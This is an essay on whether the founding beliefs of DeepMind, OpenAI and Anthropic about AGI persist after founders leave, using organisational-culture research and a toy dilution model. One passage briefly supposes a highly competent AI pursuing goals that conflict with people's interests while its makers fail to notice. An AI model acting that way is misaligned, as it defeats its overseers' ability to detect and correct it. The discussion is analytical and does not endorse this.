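# Whether an AI lab's founding beliefs about AGI survive the departure of its founders

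## What are an AI lab's founding beliefs, and what would it mean for them to last?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, each began as a small group who expected someone to build AGI and had firm views on who that should be. DeepMind's founders started the company in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. OpenAI's founders announced it as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up their own company in 2021. Most of OpenAI's founders have since left, while Anthropic's have stayed, and all three organisations now employ thousands of people who had no part in the founding. The founders offered their beliefs as a reason to trust them with AGI, and that reason no longer holds if later staff and managers do not share those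 beliefs.

"AI lab" is the field's loose name for such a company, even where research is no longer most of what it does. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, uses a more exact term, "frontier developer", for anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. That definition suits a regulator, but it would leave out the OpenAI of 2015, which had pledges of $1 billion and no models. For a question about founding beliefs, the better test is whether the founders set the organisation up with AGI in mind.

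### What the labs mean by AGI

The term "AGI" has never had one meaning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can reason with general knowledge. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper.

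Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions compare the system with a person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires it to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness. In a paper written at Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, against a representative sample of adults, and profiling its strengths and weaknesses.

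AGI has so many definitions that a lab's leaders can keep the word and change what they mean by it, so whether a lab still believes in AGI depends on the definition. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its co-founder and president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When one of them asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term. Brockman also said that he personally thought "we're there", but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he gave no definition or test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older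 definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

### Five beliefs

The founders' beliefs about AGI break down into five claims: it is feasible, it is near, it is dangerous, certain people should benefit from it, and the lab must therefore act in a certain way.

Only a minority thought AGI was feasible when DeepMind's founders made it their mission to develop it and use it to solve humanity's problems. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he used to raise the subject with job applicants to see how they reacted, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". OpenAI's founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) was more guarded. It said that researchers would keep gradually reducing the constraints on AI, and that "in the extreme case" AI would reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task. It used the term "human-level AI" rather than AGI.

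OpenAI's founders did not say whether AGI was near. In 2015 they called the arrival of human-level AI hard to predict, and the 2018 Charter says the timeline "remains uncertain". Legg was far more definite, giving even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), written two years after the company's founding, says that very large effects from AI will start "perhaps in the coming decade". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and one of its founders, has since become more definite that AGI is near. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a protest against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him as expecting AGI "during this president's term". Founding beliefs can therefore also strengthen over time, which a study that looks only for weakening would miss.

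In 2015, OpenAI gave the danger half a sentence, saying it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". By 2018 it had described how harm might come about, through a late-stage race between developers with no time for adequate precautions. Anthropic describes two ways. A system much more competent than human experts might pursue goals that conflict with people's interests, and its makers might fail to notice, much as a chess novice can't pick out a grandmaster's bad moves. Fast progress might also disrupt employment and the balance of power between countries so badly that careful development becomes harder for everyone.

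OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole, and that the lab would not need to earn a financial return. They also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", according to the announcement now on OpenAI's website. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, and there the phrase ends "as is possible safely". Conn's wording is probably the original, which would mean that someone at OpenAI later removed "safely" without changing the announcement's date. One missing word is weak evidence of what anyone there thinks, but it shows that even the founding text needs checking against an early copy. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had also reworded its mission in its tax filings over the years.

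Beliefs about conduct are the most specific of the five and so the easiest to check. Before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in an email that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He imagined a Manhattan Project whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI turned this into loose rules, saying it would be a non-profit, encourage its researchers to publish, share any patents and collaborate freely. Anthropic's founders had a similar worry but adopted a different rule. They held that useful safety research requires access to the most capable models, so a safety-minded organisation has to build them, even at the risk of speeding up the AI development that worries it.

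### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter includes a rule of conduct: if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise makes sense only to someone who holds the other beliefs too. AGI must be feasible, or there is no finishing line. Somebody must be able to judge when it is two years off. A race must be dangerous enough to be worth losing on purpose, and the benefits must matter more than whose name is on the result. The drafters left a good deal open all the same. They did not name who would estimate the odds, or who would decide whether a rival was value-aligned, and a company that did not want to stand down could dispute either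 point for a long time. (In Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, the mission sentence survives and the promise is absent.)

The Charter is awkward to treat as a founding document. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported it as new on 10 April 2018, more than two years after OpenAI's launch and two months after Elon Musk, one of the two original co-chairs, had resigned. It was already a revision, since the founders had strongly encouraged publication in 2015 but now expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce it. Judged against the 2015 text, OpenAI began retreating from openness early, whereas the Charter made that retreat part of the plan. The 2015 text is the better baseline for openness and the non-profit form, but only the Charter covers the race between labs.

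### Stated, held and enacted

Quoting a charter establishes what a lab's leaders once wrote. Edgar Schein, who studied company cultures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought such documents weak evidence of anything deeper. Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, sorts culture into three levels according to how visible each is to an observer:

- Artefacts are whatever a visitor can see or hear. Buildings, dress and rituals belong here, and so do charters and published lists of values.
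- Espoused beliefs and values are the principles that members give when they explain what they do.
- Underlying assumptions are convictions that members take so much for granted that a colleague who disagrees seems foreign or crazy.

Artefacts are easy to observe and hard to interpret. Schein notes that the Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but the Egyptian ones were tombs and the Mayan ones were also temples. Espoused values can mislead too. Hewlett-Packard was proud of the consensus and teamwork of its "HP Way", yet engineers in the computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. Schein had gone further in an earlier paper, *The Role of the Founder in the Creation of Organizational Culture* (1983), where he counted only the assumptions behind a founder's written philosophy as culture, not the philosophy itself.

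Outsiders rarely get close enough to a lab to see its assumptions, so a rougher division into stated, held and enacted beliefs is more practical. Stated beliefs are what the organisation says, held beliefs are what its members think, and enacted beliefs are what its decisions imply. For example, OpenAI's promise to assist a rival is a stated belief because OpenAI published it. It is also a held belief if staff think OpenAI ought to keep it. OpenAI would enact it by ceasing to compete with the rival, or by taking the much smaller step of working out in advance how to recognise when the promise applies.

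On what philosophers call the summative view, a group believes something when most of its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* challenges this view with a case in which every member of a philosophy department privately thinks that eating meat is immoral, but nobody dares to say so. Gilbert's *Modelling collective belief* (1987) proposes instead that a group believes whatever its members jointly accept as the group's belief. Both ideas are useful for labs if kept separate, because a company can jointly accept a mission that few employees privately believe in, and most of its employees can share a fear that never appears in an official document.

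Evidence about what people at a lab believe is scarce and usually indirect. TIME reported in 2023 that an internal AGI community Legg had started at DeepMind had around 600 members, about a quarter of the staff. That suggests a good deal of interest in AGI thirteen years after the founding, but it doesn't show how many members thought AGI was dangerous, or what the rest of the staff thought.

### How belief in AGI can outlast belief in its danger

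Legg's case shows that one of the five beliefs can change while another stays the same. He told TIME that he had first settled on 2028 more than two decades earlier and had yet to change his mind. But he became less worried about the danger. In 2011 he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. By 2023, though he still acknowledged enormous risks, he saw a 70% chance that by 2028 researchers would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as intended, and said "it may not be as hard as we think". He was still at DeepMind, so the shift did not come from a successor replacing him.

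Schein's theory suggests why this might happen to a whole organisation. A founder's belief begins as one person's opinion. If the group acts on it and repeatedly gets good results, members forget that it was ever open to question. The belief that AGI is feasible gets this kind of confirmation. Anthropic recalled in 2023 that several abilities, including logical reasoning, had looked in 2019 like possible "walls" to progress, and that as AI overcame some of these, most of its people grew more convinced that progress would continue. The belief that AGI could be catastrophic has no such track record, since only a catastrophe would prove it conclusively and every uneventful release seems to count against it. Schein thought that beliefs that can't be tested depend on members reinforcing one another. If he was right, the sense of danger at a lab should depend more on who works there than the sense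 of feasibility does, and departures should weaken it more. This is an inference from a general theory, and Schein was not writing about AI.

A lab can also stop believing that AGI is near while still believing that it is dangerous. If long-term memory and the other remaining obstacles on Anthropic's 2019 list had stalled progress, its staff could reasonably have concluded that AGI was many decades off but that nobody knew how to control it. Their concern about the danger would probably have had much less money behind it.

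### Who counts as a founder, and what counts as leaving

OpenAI's 2015 announcement lists two co-chairs (Altman and Musk), a research director (Ilya Sutskever), a chief technology officer (Brockman) and seven other founding members, which makes eleven founders. It also names five advisers and six further donors, and including them would double the count. The narrower count makes more sense here, because advisers and donors did not have to run the lab. Schein similarly describes a founding group as the people who agree that an idea is worth some risk and begin to act on it together.

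Founders' agreement on the idea may be shallow. Schein observed a manufacturer whose five founders shared a view of the core mission but discovered within a few years that they had very different assumptions about how to build an organisation. The group split, leaving one man in charge. When founders fall out like this, they may never have shared a single set of beliefs, and the beliefs that last may be those of whoever won.

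Departures take several forms. Musk resigned. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. DeepMind's founders sold their company, and although Legg and Demis Hassabis stayed on, Google gained final authority. A founder can also lose authority without any announcement, and this loss matters more to the survival of beliefs than the date the founder leaves. Schein describes a retailer who never gave up his principles, but whose company outgrew them, so he had to either modify them or withdraw from parts of the business.

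A departure also cannot cause a change that came before it. OpenAI says that its leaders and Musk decided together in late 2017 to create a for-profit entity, and that talks broke down when Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. It dates Musk's resignation to February 2018. OpenAI is one side of a bitter dispute, but if its sequence is right, the belief that only a non-profit should do this work was weakening while both co-chairs were still in place.

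### Persistence, fading, reinterpretation and revision

A belief persists if the lab still states it in the original sense, its people still hold it and its decisions still fit it. It fades when the lab still states it but fewer people hold it and fewer decisions depend on it. It is reinterpreted when the lab keeps the words but changes their meaning. Brockman, a founder who never left for good, gave a fair example when he called AGI a "spiritual concept". One could in principle test for AGI as the Charter defined it, by looking at economically valuable work, but no test could show whether a spiritual concept had been reached.

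Justified revision is the hardest to identify because it can look just like fading. People should change their minds when they learn something, and a lab whose beliefs had not changed since 2015 would have ignored a decade of evidence. In 2019, OpenAI hesitated to release its language model GPT-2 for fear of its effects on society. Altman's 2026 statement of principles calls that "a misplaced worry". He is surely right about GPT-2, but the harmlessness of a weak model is poor evidence about the strong ones the founders feared. He concludes that a lab should release models step by step and learn from each. He could still be right, but his conclusion is harder to accept on his word alone because it suits a company that sells access to models.

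A revision is easier to trust when the people making it said beforehand what would change their minds. Anthropic came close to this in 2023, when it described three scenarios in which existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient, safety takes a substantial scientific effort, or safety is essentially unsolvable. In the first, Anthropic would turn to helping policymakers with other problems. In the last, it would sound the alarm and push to prevent the development of dangerous AI. It also warned that the last scenario might look like the first until very powerful systems exist. By that reasoning, a run of well-behaved models would not be enough to justify dropping the belief that AGI is dangerous.

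## How do founders' beliefs spread through an organisation and reach later recruits?

An AI lab's founders can write their beliefs about AGI into its charter, but they can't make the people they hire share them. Recruits arrive with their own opinions, and at a fast-growing lab they soon outnumber the original staff. A founding belief lasts only if newcomers already hold it or adopt it after joining, and if enough of the people who hold it stay.

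Companies have a practical reason to want their founders' beliefs to spread. *Set in Stone* (2026), a statistical study of whether corporate culture persists, draws on an argument from economics that no contract can cover every situation employees will face, so a firm whose staff share beliefs can delegate more and monitor less. A lab trying to build AGI will presumably meet many situations for which nobody has written a rule.

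### What the founding fixes

The classic account of why an organisation's origins matter is a 1965 essay by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. He argued that founders build with what is available at the time, including the technology, the labour and the accepted ways of running things, and that the result often lasts long after conditions have changed. Industries older than the factory, such as farming, still relied heavily on unpaid family workers when he wrote. He thought an old form might persist because it was still the most efficient, because people had a stake in keeping it or had built an ideology around it, or because the organisation faced too little competition to need a better one.

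At an AI lab, vested interests and ideology are the most likely of these to protect a founding belief. The leading labs compete hard, and a belief that AGI is dangerous is not obviously efficient if it slows releases.

Later researchers called this process imprinting, after the way a newly hatched gosling attaches itself to the first moving thing it sees. An organisation can go through it more than once. Bednar and Brown (2023), in *Organizational Ghosts*, note that founders can infuse their values into an organisation when it is susceptible, including during times of change as well as at the founding. A crisis may therefore give a later leader much the same opportunity that the founders had.

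Stinchcombe's theory is about structures, so it is a better guide to a lab's legal form or division of labour than to what its researchers think. It also does not explain how someone hired ten years after the founding comes to share a founder's opinion.

### How founders teach

Schein took up that problem in his 1983 paper on founders. He thought that founders embed their beliefs by teaching, though often without meaning to, and that the group then teaches newcomers whatever has seemed to work. He listed ten ways in which leaders get their message across, running roughly from the most explicit to the least:

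1. Formal statements, such as charters, creeds and recruitment materials
2. The design of buildings and offices
3. Deliberate role modelling, teaching and coaching
4. Explicit rewards, status and promotion criteria
5. Stories and legends about important people and events
6. What leaders pay attention to, measure and control
7. How leaders react to critical incidents and crises
8. The organisation's structure, including who reports to whom
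9. Its systems and procedures, including who gets which information
10. The criteria, often unconscious, by which leaders hire, promote and get rid of people

In Schein's experience, the most powerful of these were role modelling, what leaders pay attention to and how they react to critical events. He did not include charters among them. One founder he described, a retailer, phoned the office at a set time every day while on holiday, and later did the same from his winter home in semi-retirement. Staff who took those calls could learn that details mattered without reading a policy document. Another founder, a manufacturer, would get publicly angry with managers who overran a budget without warning him. He could excuse a bad result, but not a manager's failure to foresee it. The equivalent at an AI lab might be what the chief executive asks about first when a new model is ready, or what happens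 to a researcher who wants to delay it.

Founders differ in how much they try to pass on their beliefs. Schein describes a man who set up financial companies, handed each one to managers he trusted and judged them on financial performance. The companies' cultures varied widely because they came from the managers.

Founders can also teach contradictory things. The manufacturer's official messages stressed commitment to customers, but he and his engineers privately assumed they already knew what customers wanted. When the market changed and customers began to complain, parts of the company could not take in the complaints. A lab founder who warned about the dangers of AGI but promoted whoever shipped fastest would probably pass on both attitudes, and staff would find the second more useful for their careers.

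Schein based this on a dozen or more entrepreneurs he had observed over several decades, some of them as a consultant. His cases are detailed, but he had no control group, and his judgement about which mechanisms are most powerful is an experienced observer's opinion.

He says that founders who own their company can insist on things that are inefficient in the short run, such as a promise never to lay anyone off. The professional managers who succeed them own little of the company and answer to stronger boards, so they find this much harder. A successor from outside often sees the founder's costly commitments as what needs to change, and either removes them or gives up because the culture is too strong. Expensive caution at an AI lab looks like a commitment of this kind.

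Schein thought that a founder's culture could evolve successfully only through "hybrids", managers who had grown up in the company and kept its main assumptions while adding some of their own. One company's founder believed in giving every unit independence, until coordinating them became too expensive. He began to look for successors among his manufacturing managers, who also believed in autonomy but had learned on the factory floor that some work needs tight control. Their colleagues found them rather hard-nosed but were relieved that the founder had not picked outsiders. Because a hybrid keeps only some of the founder's assumptions, few might remain after several such successions.

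### Who joins and who leaves

Beliefs can also spread through an organisation without anyone changing their mind. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that people are drawn to organisations whose members resemble them, that organisations select applicants who seem to fit, and that those who don't fit tend to leave. He traced this cycle of attraction, selection and attrition back to the founder's goals. The staff become more alike over the years, so beliefs that seem to have spread by persuasion may instead reflect who joined and who stayed. Schneider also worried that an organisation could become too uniform to adapt. At DeepMind, Shane Legg had a habit of raising AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted, which would have filtered them even if he didn't intend it to.

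Such a filter works best while the belief is unpopular. Anyone who joined a company in 2010 to build AGI probably shared the belief, or was at least comfortable working with people who did. A lab with famous products and high salaries also attracts people who join for those reasons.

Attrition can also make the founders' beliefs less common in a lab. If the lab's priorities move away from those beliefs, employees who still hold them no longer fit. When they leave, the remaining staff become more uniform in the new view.

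Van den Steen's economics paper *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (2010) shows mathematically how a firm can end up with shared beliefs, often without intending to, through screening, self-sorting and learning that the manager directs. An earlier working paper of the same title explains the self-sorting. When results depend on making correct decisions, people who think they are right want colleagues who share their beliefs, because they expect those colleagues to "do the right thing". This explanation doesn't require people to enjoy the company of like-minded colleagues.

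People who work together then come to agree even more, because they learn from the same evidence and their manager influences what that evidence is. If a lab's managers assign most of its researchers to ever larger models, the staff will learn a lot about what larger models can do and less about the alternatives.

Van den Steen predicts that shared beliefs will be stronger in a firm that is old and successful, lets its staff make important decisions and has a manager with strong views. He also predicts that the most important employees in a firm will agree with one another more than the rest do. This suggests that an AI lab's senior researchers will agree about AGI more than its facilities staff do. Van den Steen warns against assuming that a strong culture makes a firm succeed, because success may instead produce the strong culture.

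The same paper shows how a culture can persist despite turnover. A firm that keeps screening for the same beliefs will replace the people who leave with others like them. A founder's departure differs from ordinary turnover because the founder may have decided what to screen for. If the next chief executive has other beliefs, the same screening starts to spread those instead.

Public agreement can also be misleading. Van den Steen and Li (2020) point out in *Birds of a Feather* that people may enforce norms they don't believe in. At a lab where everyone is supposed to take catastrophic risk seriously, a sceptical recruit might learn to talk about it fluently and even to correct colleagues who don't. People would then still state the founders' belief, and perhaps act on it in some decisions, after most of them had stopped holding it.

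### Authority and memory after the founder has gone

The sociologist Max Weber called authority charismatic when people follow a leader for personal qualities, and he thought it unstable. When the leader is gone, followers who have built their lives around that person want the movement to continue, so they turn the authority into something more routine. They may accept a successor the leader named, look to the leader's family, or attach the authority to an office, so that whoever holds the office inherits it. These arrangements settle who is in charge, but they don't ensure that the successor shares the founder's beliefs. A lab's staff could defer to a new chief executive as they did to a founder, and adopt different beliefs about AGI as a result.

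Bednar and Brown cite a 1986 study by Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer, who found that Alcoholics Anonymous had embedded its founder's values so thoroughly in its structures and processes that his death seemed to have "only scant effects". At the National Council on Alcoholism, the founder's successor "diluted and confused" her influence, and conflict followed. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that beliefs last better when people act on them every week than when they depend on the next leader's understanding of them.

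Some leaders continue to influence staff after they leave, through how they are remembered. Bednar and Brown call a departed member an "organizational ghost" if remaining members think that person embodied the organisation's values and identity. They studied two family-owned American book printers, Edwards Brothers and Malloy, which were merging. At each company, they asked 20 current employees to tell its history along a blank timeline. Together, the employees named 106 former colleagues, but only Herb Upton of Malloy and Marty Edwards of Edwards Brothers came up in every interview at their own company.

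A later leader can evidently replace the founder as the person staff think of when they ask what the company stands for. Neither Upton nor Edwards was a founder. Upton had bought Malloy from Jim Malloy and run it for almost 40 years, and Edwards had spent 43 years at his family's firm, 18 of them as chief executive. Their employees had seen a lot of them and thought they were competent and kind. One said of Upton that "Herb is, to a lot of people, Malloy".

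Bednar and Brown found that the two men's influence lasted partly through objects and places that reminded people of them, such as the office Malloy still kept for Upton 15 years after he retired. Successors also kept up the men's habits, including Upton's practice of learning every employee's name. The companies created deliberate memorials too. For more than 15 years, Malloy announced its monthly results on life-size cardboard figures of Upton, smiling for good months and stern for bad ones.

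These memories sometimes restrained the people in charge. When John Edwards, Marty's son and successor, wanted to take a risk, his executives would tell him that his father would never have done it. He told the researchers that "his ghost is in the hallway". But managers could also use the memory of the two men to win support for their own plans. To announce the merger, they sent out a newsletter with pictures of Upton and Marty Edwards and encouraging words from each. Upton was alive and supported the merger, but Edwards had died in 2006, and his words came from a letter about teamwork from the 1980s. One executive nevertheless said of the two men, "We have their blessing." A lab's managers could claim an absent founder's support in the same way, even if the founder had died and could not object.

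The effect weakened among newer staff. One Malloy employee said that Upton's legacy was "definitely with the older crowd", and a colleague at Edwards Brothers expected Marty to remain head of the family until nobody there remembered him. Bednar and Brown chose interviewees partly for their long experience, so they probably heard from the people most influenced by the two men. The average employee at Edwards Brothers had been there more than ten years. Few people at an AI lab have worked with its founders for that long, though recruits can read the founders' essays and watch their interviews.

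### Harrison and Carroll's model of cultural transmission

Hiring, teaching and departures all happen at once, so their combined effect is hard to judge by intuition. In 1991 J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll published a mathematical model of the process and explored it by computer simulation. Their book *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (Harrison and Carroll 2021, first published in 2006) extends the model to cases such as mergers, top management teams and terrorist organisations.

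Each simulated employee has a level of "enculturation", which measures how closely that person fits the culture that management wants. The levels change through three processes:

- **Hiring.** The firm replaces people who leave and adds more if it is growing. Applicants differ in how well they already fit, and the firm can be more or less selective.
- **Socialisation.** Managers pull employees towards the desired culture through training, retreats and bonuses, and colleagues put pressure on one another.
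- **Turnover.** Some people leave for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer elsewhere. Others leave because they don't fit, which Harrison and Carroll call alienation.

Hiring, socialisation and turnover affect one another. Fast growth brings in many newcomers, who lower the average cultural fit if they match the culture less well than existing staff. When a firm hires selectively, its recruits need less socialisation. Turnover creates vacancies that the firm may fill with people who fit less well, but it can also remove the people who fit worst, so a firm with many departures doesn't necessarily have a weak culture.

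Harrison and Carroll ran the 1991 model for several types of organisation, including Japanese-style firms with careful hiring and long careers, and American manufacturers with less of both. The simulated cultures generally stabilised even as people joined and left. In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* (2002), Carroll and Harrison let every member influence every other, and the strength of each tie changed with how alike the two people were. This network also stabilised. In simulated mergers, growth slowed the blending of the two cultures and shrinkage sped it up.

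LaPlante (2006), who interviewed Carroll for Stanford's business school, reports that the strongest effects in the merger version came from selective hiring, socialisation by management and alienation (making misfits feel unwelcome until they resign, for example by ignoring them or giving them unpleasant work). Carroll told her to treat this finding "with caution", because it rests on the specific assumptions of a theoretical model, so it doesn't establish that firms should alienate misfits. The same caution applies to all the simulation results, which show what would happen if firms worked as Harrison and Carroll assumed.

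### A simplified calculation of dilution

A much cruder calculation than Harrison and Carroll's shows how quickly growth can dilute a belief. The numbers are invented and do not describe any real lab. Let *m* be the average strength of a belief among staff, from 0 to 1, and *h* its average strength among recruits when they arrive. Let *f* be the share of staff at the end of a year who joined during that year. Let *k* be the strength of socialisation, from 0 if recruits keep the beliefs they came with to 1 if they fully adopt the existing average within the year.

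Suppose that the people who leave are typical of the staff. The old staff, a share 1 − *f* of the total, still average *m*. The newcomers have moved from *h* to *h* + *k*(*m* − *h*). The new average is therefore

new *m* = (1 − *f*)*m* + *f*[*h* + *k*(*m* − *h*)]

Subtracting *h* from both sides gives

new *m* − *h* = (*m* − *h*)[1 − *f*(1 − *k*)]

So the gap between staff and recruits shrinks each year by the factor 1 − *f*(1 − *k*).

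Take a lab of 100 people that grows by 50% in a year while 15% of its original staff leave, which is slower growth than OpenAI's after it released ChatGPT. It ends the year with 150 people, of whom 85 were there at the start and 65 are new, so *f* is 65/150, or about 0.43. If the belief starts at 0.9 among staff and is always 0.4 among recruits, the average changes as follows:

| Strength of socialisation | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
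|---|---|---|---|
| None (*k* = 0) | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Moderate (*k* = 0.5) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Strong (*k* = 0.9) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Strong socialisation slows the fading of the belief, which makes a large difference over three years. But unless *k* is exactly 1, the average keeps falling, because each year's recruits learn from colleagues whose own belief is already a little weaker. It falls towards 0.4, a level set by hiring.

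Hiring believers can therefore matter as much as keeping the old staff. With moderate socialisation, average belief after three years is 0.64. It would be 0.69 if every employee stayed, or if people left at the usual rate but new recruits' belief averaged 0.5 instead of 0.4. Perfect retention has so little effect because growth alone would reduce the original 100 people to 30% of the staff after three years.

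The result changes if managers teach a fixed standard instead of what the average employee believes. Suppose they move recruits halfway from 0.4 towards a standard of 0.9. The average then settles at 0.65, much as Harrison and Carroll's simulated cultures settle. If a new chief executive lowered the standard to 0.6, the average would gradually fall to 0.5, even if hiring and turnover didn't change. In this version, a founder's departure matters mainly if it changes what managers teach.

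### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts everyone equally, although a chief executive's belief affects far more decisions than a new engineer's. A lab with a low average level of belief could still act on the founders' beliefs if the believers held the senior posts, and a lab with a high average could ignore them.

It also assumes that the people who leave are typical. Suppose the average belief is 0.7 and 15% of staff leave. If the leavers are sceptics at 0.4, the average among those who stay rises to 0.75, and if they are full believers at 1, it falls to 0.65. Two labs with the same turnover could therefore move in opposite directions, so a count of departures is not much use without some idea of what the leavers believed.

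Financial incentives may also change what employees believe. Employees who own shares may support a faster release while still thinking AGI is just as dangerous, but if they do this often enough, they may find reasons to think it is less dangerous. As AI improves, more applicants will already believe that AGI is feasible when they arrive, which would sustain that belief without any effort from the lab, but they may not also be worried about AGI.

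Finally, the calculation leaves out leaders who try to change the culture. This may be hard to do. Stanford GSB's *Great Company Culture Is More Than Creating a Nice Place to Work*, an interview about a book by Carroll and Jennifer Chatman, describes leaders who are unsure how to influence culture and fall back on a few familiar methods, such as training and communications. But leaders can change what the organisation does without first changing what its members think. A new chief executive who cancelled a lab's safety tests would change its enacted beliefs immediately without changing *m*.

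## Does a company's culture outlast its founders?

A company's general culture usually changes slowly, and a new chief executive rarely changes it for long. Founders' ideas about how to run the company are less likely to last, because their successors often have different ones. This research covers thousands of ordinary companies and measures things such as how much executives talk about teamwork, so it is only indirect evidence about beliefs as specific as those of an AI lab's founders.

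### Scoring culture from what executives say

*Set in Stone*, a finance study, scored the culture of 6,917 companies on American stock exchanges between 2002 and 2021. It used transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors and analysts, but only the question-and-answer part, which executives can't fully script. A machine-learning method expanded seed words for each of five values (innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork) into a dictionary of related terms. A company scores higher on a value in years when its executives use more of that value's terms, and its overall culture score is the sum of the five.

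The score measures stated values, which may not match how a company behaves, because executives at a dishonest company can talk about integrity as fluently as anyone else. The score could also look stable because a company runs its calls the same way every quarter. To check this, the researchers applied their method to about four million anonymous employee reviews on the website Glassdoor. Culture was persistent by this measure too, so executives' speaking habits probably don't explain the result.

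Each year the researchers sorted the companies into four groups by score and followed each group for ten years. The top group's average fell from 23.0 to 20.1, while the bottom group's rose from 8.8 to 12.0. The gap narrowed from 14.2 points to 8.1, so more than half of it remained after a decade. Most of the narrowing happened in the first few years, and some of it is probably noise, because a company with an unusually high score one year is likely to be closer to its normal level the next.

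### The company or its chief executive

A stable culture could belong to the company, or it could just reflect a long-serving chief executive. To separate the two, the researchers fitted a model with a separate constant, or fixed effect, for each company, chief executive and year, using the 2,587 larger companies for which they had the necessary data on executives. Company effects accounted for 86% of the variation that the model explained, chief-executive effects for 13% and year effects for 1%.

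This split is less certain than it looks because the two sets of constants overlap a great deal. Most chief executives in the sample ran only one company, and many companies had only one chief executive throughout. Company effects alone explained 61% of the variation in culture, and chief-executive effects alone explained 60%. The researchers therefore looked separately at 122 companies that had employed a chief executive who also ran another company in the sample. In this group, the chief executives' share fell to 1% and the companies' share rose to 95%.

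That is fairly good evidence that a professional manager doesn't usually remake a company's culture. It is weaker evidence about founders, because many of them have run only one large company, so there is no second company to compare it with.

A company effect is also broader than a founder's legacy. It includes everything about a company that stays constant, such as the kind of customer it serves. A maker of medical devices, for instance, would presumably talk about quality whoever had founded it. The researchers looked for the founders' own influence in their backgrounds. Founders who had started work during a recession, for example, built companies that scored about 0.9 points lower, against an average of 13.4. The researchers also inferred founders' attitudes to uncertainty from the countries their surnames came from, which is a crude measure. Together, all the background measures and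 company characteristics such as size explained less than 14% of the variation in companies' earliest available scores. Many of those scores date from long after the founding, so the founders' true influence may well have been larger.

### What remains without the founders

A more direct test covers 1,236 companies that went public in 2002 or later. The researchers compared each company's culture score in the year it went public with its later scores. After controlling for industry, size, age, debt and several other factors, they found that a difference of one standard deviation between companies' scores in that year predicted a difference of 0.452 standard deviations later. Among the other company characteristics, the best predictor was market value relative to book value, with an effect of 0.167.

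These companies' cultures might have lasted because their founders stayed and maintained them. To test this, the researchers dropped every year in which they knew a company's founder was still chief executive or a director, which cut the sample from 6,670 observations to 6,011. Early culture still predicted later culture in this smaller sample, but its influence faded with time. They estimate that a one-point difference between two companies when they went public corresponds to a difference of about half a point soon afterwards and a third of a point ten years later. In the full sample, the fading was too slight to distinguish from chance.

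Even this may understate how much the founders' presence matters. Dropping the years when founders were in charge removed only a tenth of the observations, surprisingly few for companies that had recently gone public. The researchers had looked up founders' names only for companies that had at some point belonged to the S&P 1500, an index of larger American firms, and many newly public companies never join it. Some founders were probably still in charge at companies in the supposedly founder-free sample, so culture may fade faster without its founders than the researchers estimated.

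The study also tracked culture scores after a change of chief executive. In 193 cases a non-founder succeeded a founder, and scores did not change significantly over the next three years. When one non-founder replaced another, scores shifted for two years and then returned to their earlier level. The researchers suggest that founders may deliberately pick successors who suit the culture. With only 193 cases, though, the study could have missed a moderate change.

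Scores also shifted for two years after a chief executive left because of poor performance, but the shift reversed in the third year. Even when at least half of the top executives left as well, the old culture eventually returned. This is the study's closest parallel to the departure of most of a lab's founders, but it is a weak one because the typical company in the sample was 29 years old by 2021, so few of the executives who left can have been founders.

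A culture that outlasts its founder may not be one people want to keep. After Uber's founder Travis Kalanick stepped down, his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, tried to change the company's aggressive "macho" culture. A year later he acknowledged that progress was far slower than he had hoped. At an AI lab, the founders' competitiveness could also last while their caution disappeared.

### Founders' blueprints and their successors' blueprints

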